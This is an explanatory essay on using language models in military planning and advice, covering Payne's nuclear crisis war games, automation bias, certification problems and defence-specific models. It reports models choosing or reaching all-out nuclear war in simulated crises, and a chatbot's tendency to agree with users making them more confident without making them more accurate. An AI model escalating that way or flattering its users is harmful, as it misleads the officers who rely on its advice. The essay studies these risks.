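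GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one, which its opponents exploited, but became far more aggressive in games with one and usually won. All six of its wins in twelve games against rivals came in games with deadlines. This would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins were distributed at random, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but reached it twice because the accident rule made its action more extreme. Gemini chose it once.

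Payne's games don't show how a model would behave as an adviser in a real crisis. The states were fictional, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as pieces in a game. People might do the same, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He does cite a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts given the same US–China crisis scenario.

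Together, the studies suggest that a model's level of aggression is the wrong thing to measure. Elbaum and Panter made a model more restrained, but in Payne's games the most restrained model lost every open-ended game against a rival. A good strategist knows when to stand firm and when to give way. The models in Payne's study understood much of the theory, but their choices depended too much on how the problem was framed.

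### Whether people keep checking

The usual safeguard is to use a model only for advice and leave the decision to a person. Rivera and colleagues warn that this can fail if people start following the advice with little thought, since the model is then effectively making the decisions.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* collects evidence that this happens. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes followed a model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory warned that wide use of the models can make people reason alike,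 which could discourage analysts from following unusual hunches that turn out to be right.

These findings are about users in general, and soldiers trained to check their equipment might do better. But the article found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects on its own staff. It should monitor them, because a better model can lead to worse results if people check its output less carefully. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its reports and a careful officer catches 90% of those mistakes. Then 0.2% of reports go out with a mistake. If a new model halves the mistakes to 1%, but the officer trusts it more and catches only 30%, the share rises to 0.7%.

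Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, expects the effect of chatbots to depend on the user. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), he writes that a chatbot can quickly produce a mediocre document from scratch, but turning a very good document into an excellent one takes skill and knowledge of the subject. He worries most about senior officers, who hear fewer honest objections as they rise in rank and now have a flattering chatbot available all day.

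### The case for defence-specific systems

The Royal Australian Air Force states that general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements. Three good reasons support this view, and they apply more to the front line than to headquarters.

The largest models run in data centres, which a unit can't reach if the enemy is jamming its radio. Computing power is scarce even at headquarters. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department didn't have enough capacity to put AI into everything and needed models of the right size for each job.

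Certification is also harder for a general model, because testers can't list everything that 1.7 million people will ask a chatbot the way they can list the conditions a missile's guidance system will meet. Task Force Lima, a US defence group set up in 2023, found more than 180 uses for generative AI, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Testing 180 uses this way would take about 540,000 attempts, and the tester would have to start again with each new model.

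In practice, approval has been slower than development but much less thorough than this. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and ChatGPT became available almost seven months later. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the department approved it for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security testing can show that a system protects its data, but not that its advice is sound.

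A supplier may not know which uses to test. Washington Technology reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. An Anthropic official said the company's main worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets. Anthropic had also sought a promise that the military would not use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The dispute led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge ruled the label unlawful in August.

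The last reason is a shortage of data. Wars between modern armies are rare, much of what armies know is secret, and enemies deliberately keep details of their newest equipment off the public web. A language model trained on all the published doctrine can still lack any information about what a new radar jammer does.

### Tuning, shrinking and directing

Supporters of general models answer that developers can adapt them. Scale AI made Defense Llama by training Meta's open model Llama further on military doctrine and the laws of war. Chinese developers also adapted Llama to make ChatBIT, a model for analysing intelligence from public sources. MilChat, a small model for looking up enemy equipment, works without a network connection. Its roughly 7 billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common size, so they fit on an ordinary laptop.

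Tuning teaches a model military vocabulary and rules, but it can't supply experience that nobody has recorded. A model small enough to run on a laptop also lacks much of the breadth that makes a large one attractive. MilChat is therefore better evidence that the method behind language models works than that one general model can do everything.

For office work, the department has largely replaced its earlier tools with commercial general models. The earlier tools included what James Mazol, a senior research official, called "homebrew, bespoke models", some of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory. GPT-4 similarly outperformed Bloomberg's financial model on most tasks. Mazol said the department would also put the commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

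A general model can also direct specialised ones. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines satellite images, radar and social-media posts. Separate systems detect vehicles in the images and extract information from the text, and a language model could turn their results into a briefing. Project Maven has grown into a broader platform, the Maven Smart System, which has more than 100,000 users.

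Suppose an enemy parks 90 inflatable tanks beside ten real ones, and the image recogniser classifies them all as real. A language model that relies on that output will write a fluent briefing about 100 tanks. A better one might flag the lack of fuel trucks and track marks as a reason to doubt the count. General knowledge would be valuable here because no one would have to train the recogniser on that trick. The published trials haven't shown whether current models do this reliably.

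### Expecting too much and adopting too little

Analysts warn against assuming that a model that writes well can also command, and against rejecting useful tools because of alarming experiments. Caballero and Jenkins concluded in 2024 that language models were best suited to supporting roles, not to leading strategic decisions, and Payne's results give no reason to change that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter call it premature to restrict language models in national security, partly because officials will use them anyway and need to know how to use them well.

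US policy currently tends to favor speed over caution. The White House's AI Action Plan says the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", and the Pentagon's top AI officer has called unilateral disarmament the wrong response to demands for a slowdown in AI development. That argument doesn't help an officer decide whether to trust a model with a supply plan, though it may be a fair answer to a proposal that only the United States should stop.

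In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that such debates go wrong because "military AI" covers too many things, including software that predicts engine failures, systems that recommend targets, weapons that steer themselves and chatbots that draft memos. An objection to one, such as that chatbots invent references, often doesn't apply to the others. A good record in predicting engine failures also doesn't justify using an autonomous weapon. They accept that laws may need a broad term, but want everyone else to name the particular system and explain whether it informs a decision, recommends one or carries it out.

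General models make this advice both more important and harder to follow. People could once tell roughly what a system did from the name "Project Maven", but they can tell almost nothing from the name "Gemini", because the same model can summarise a leave policy and draft a battle plan. An army therefore has to judge each use separately. It could reasonably let a model summarise maintenance records with occasional spot checks, have an officer review every line of a supply plan the model wrote, and not use it for target lists at all.
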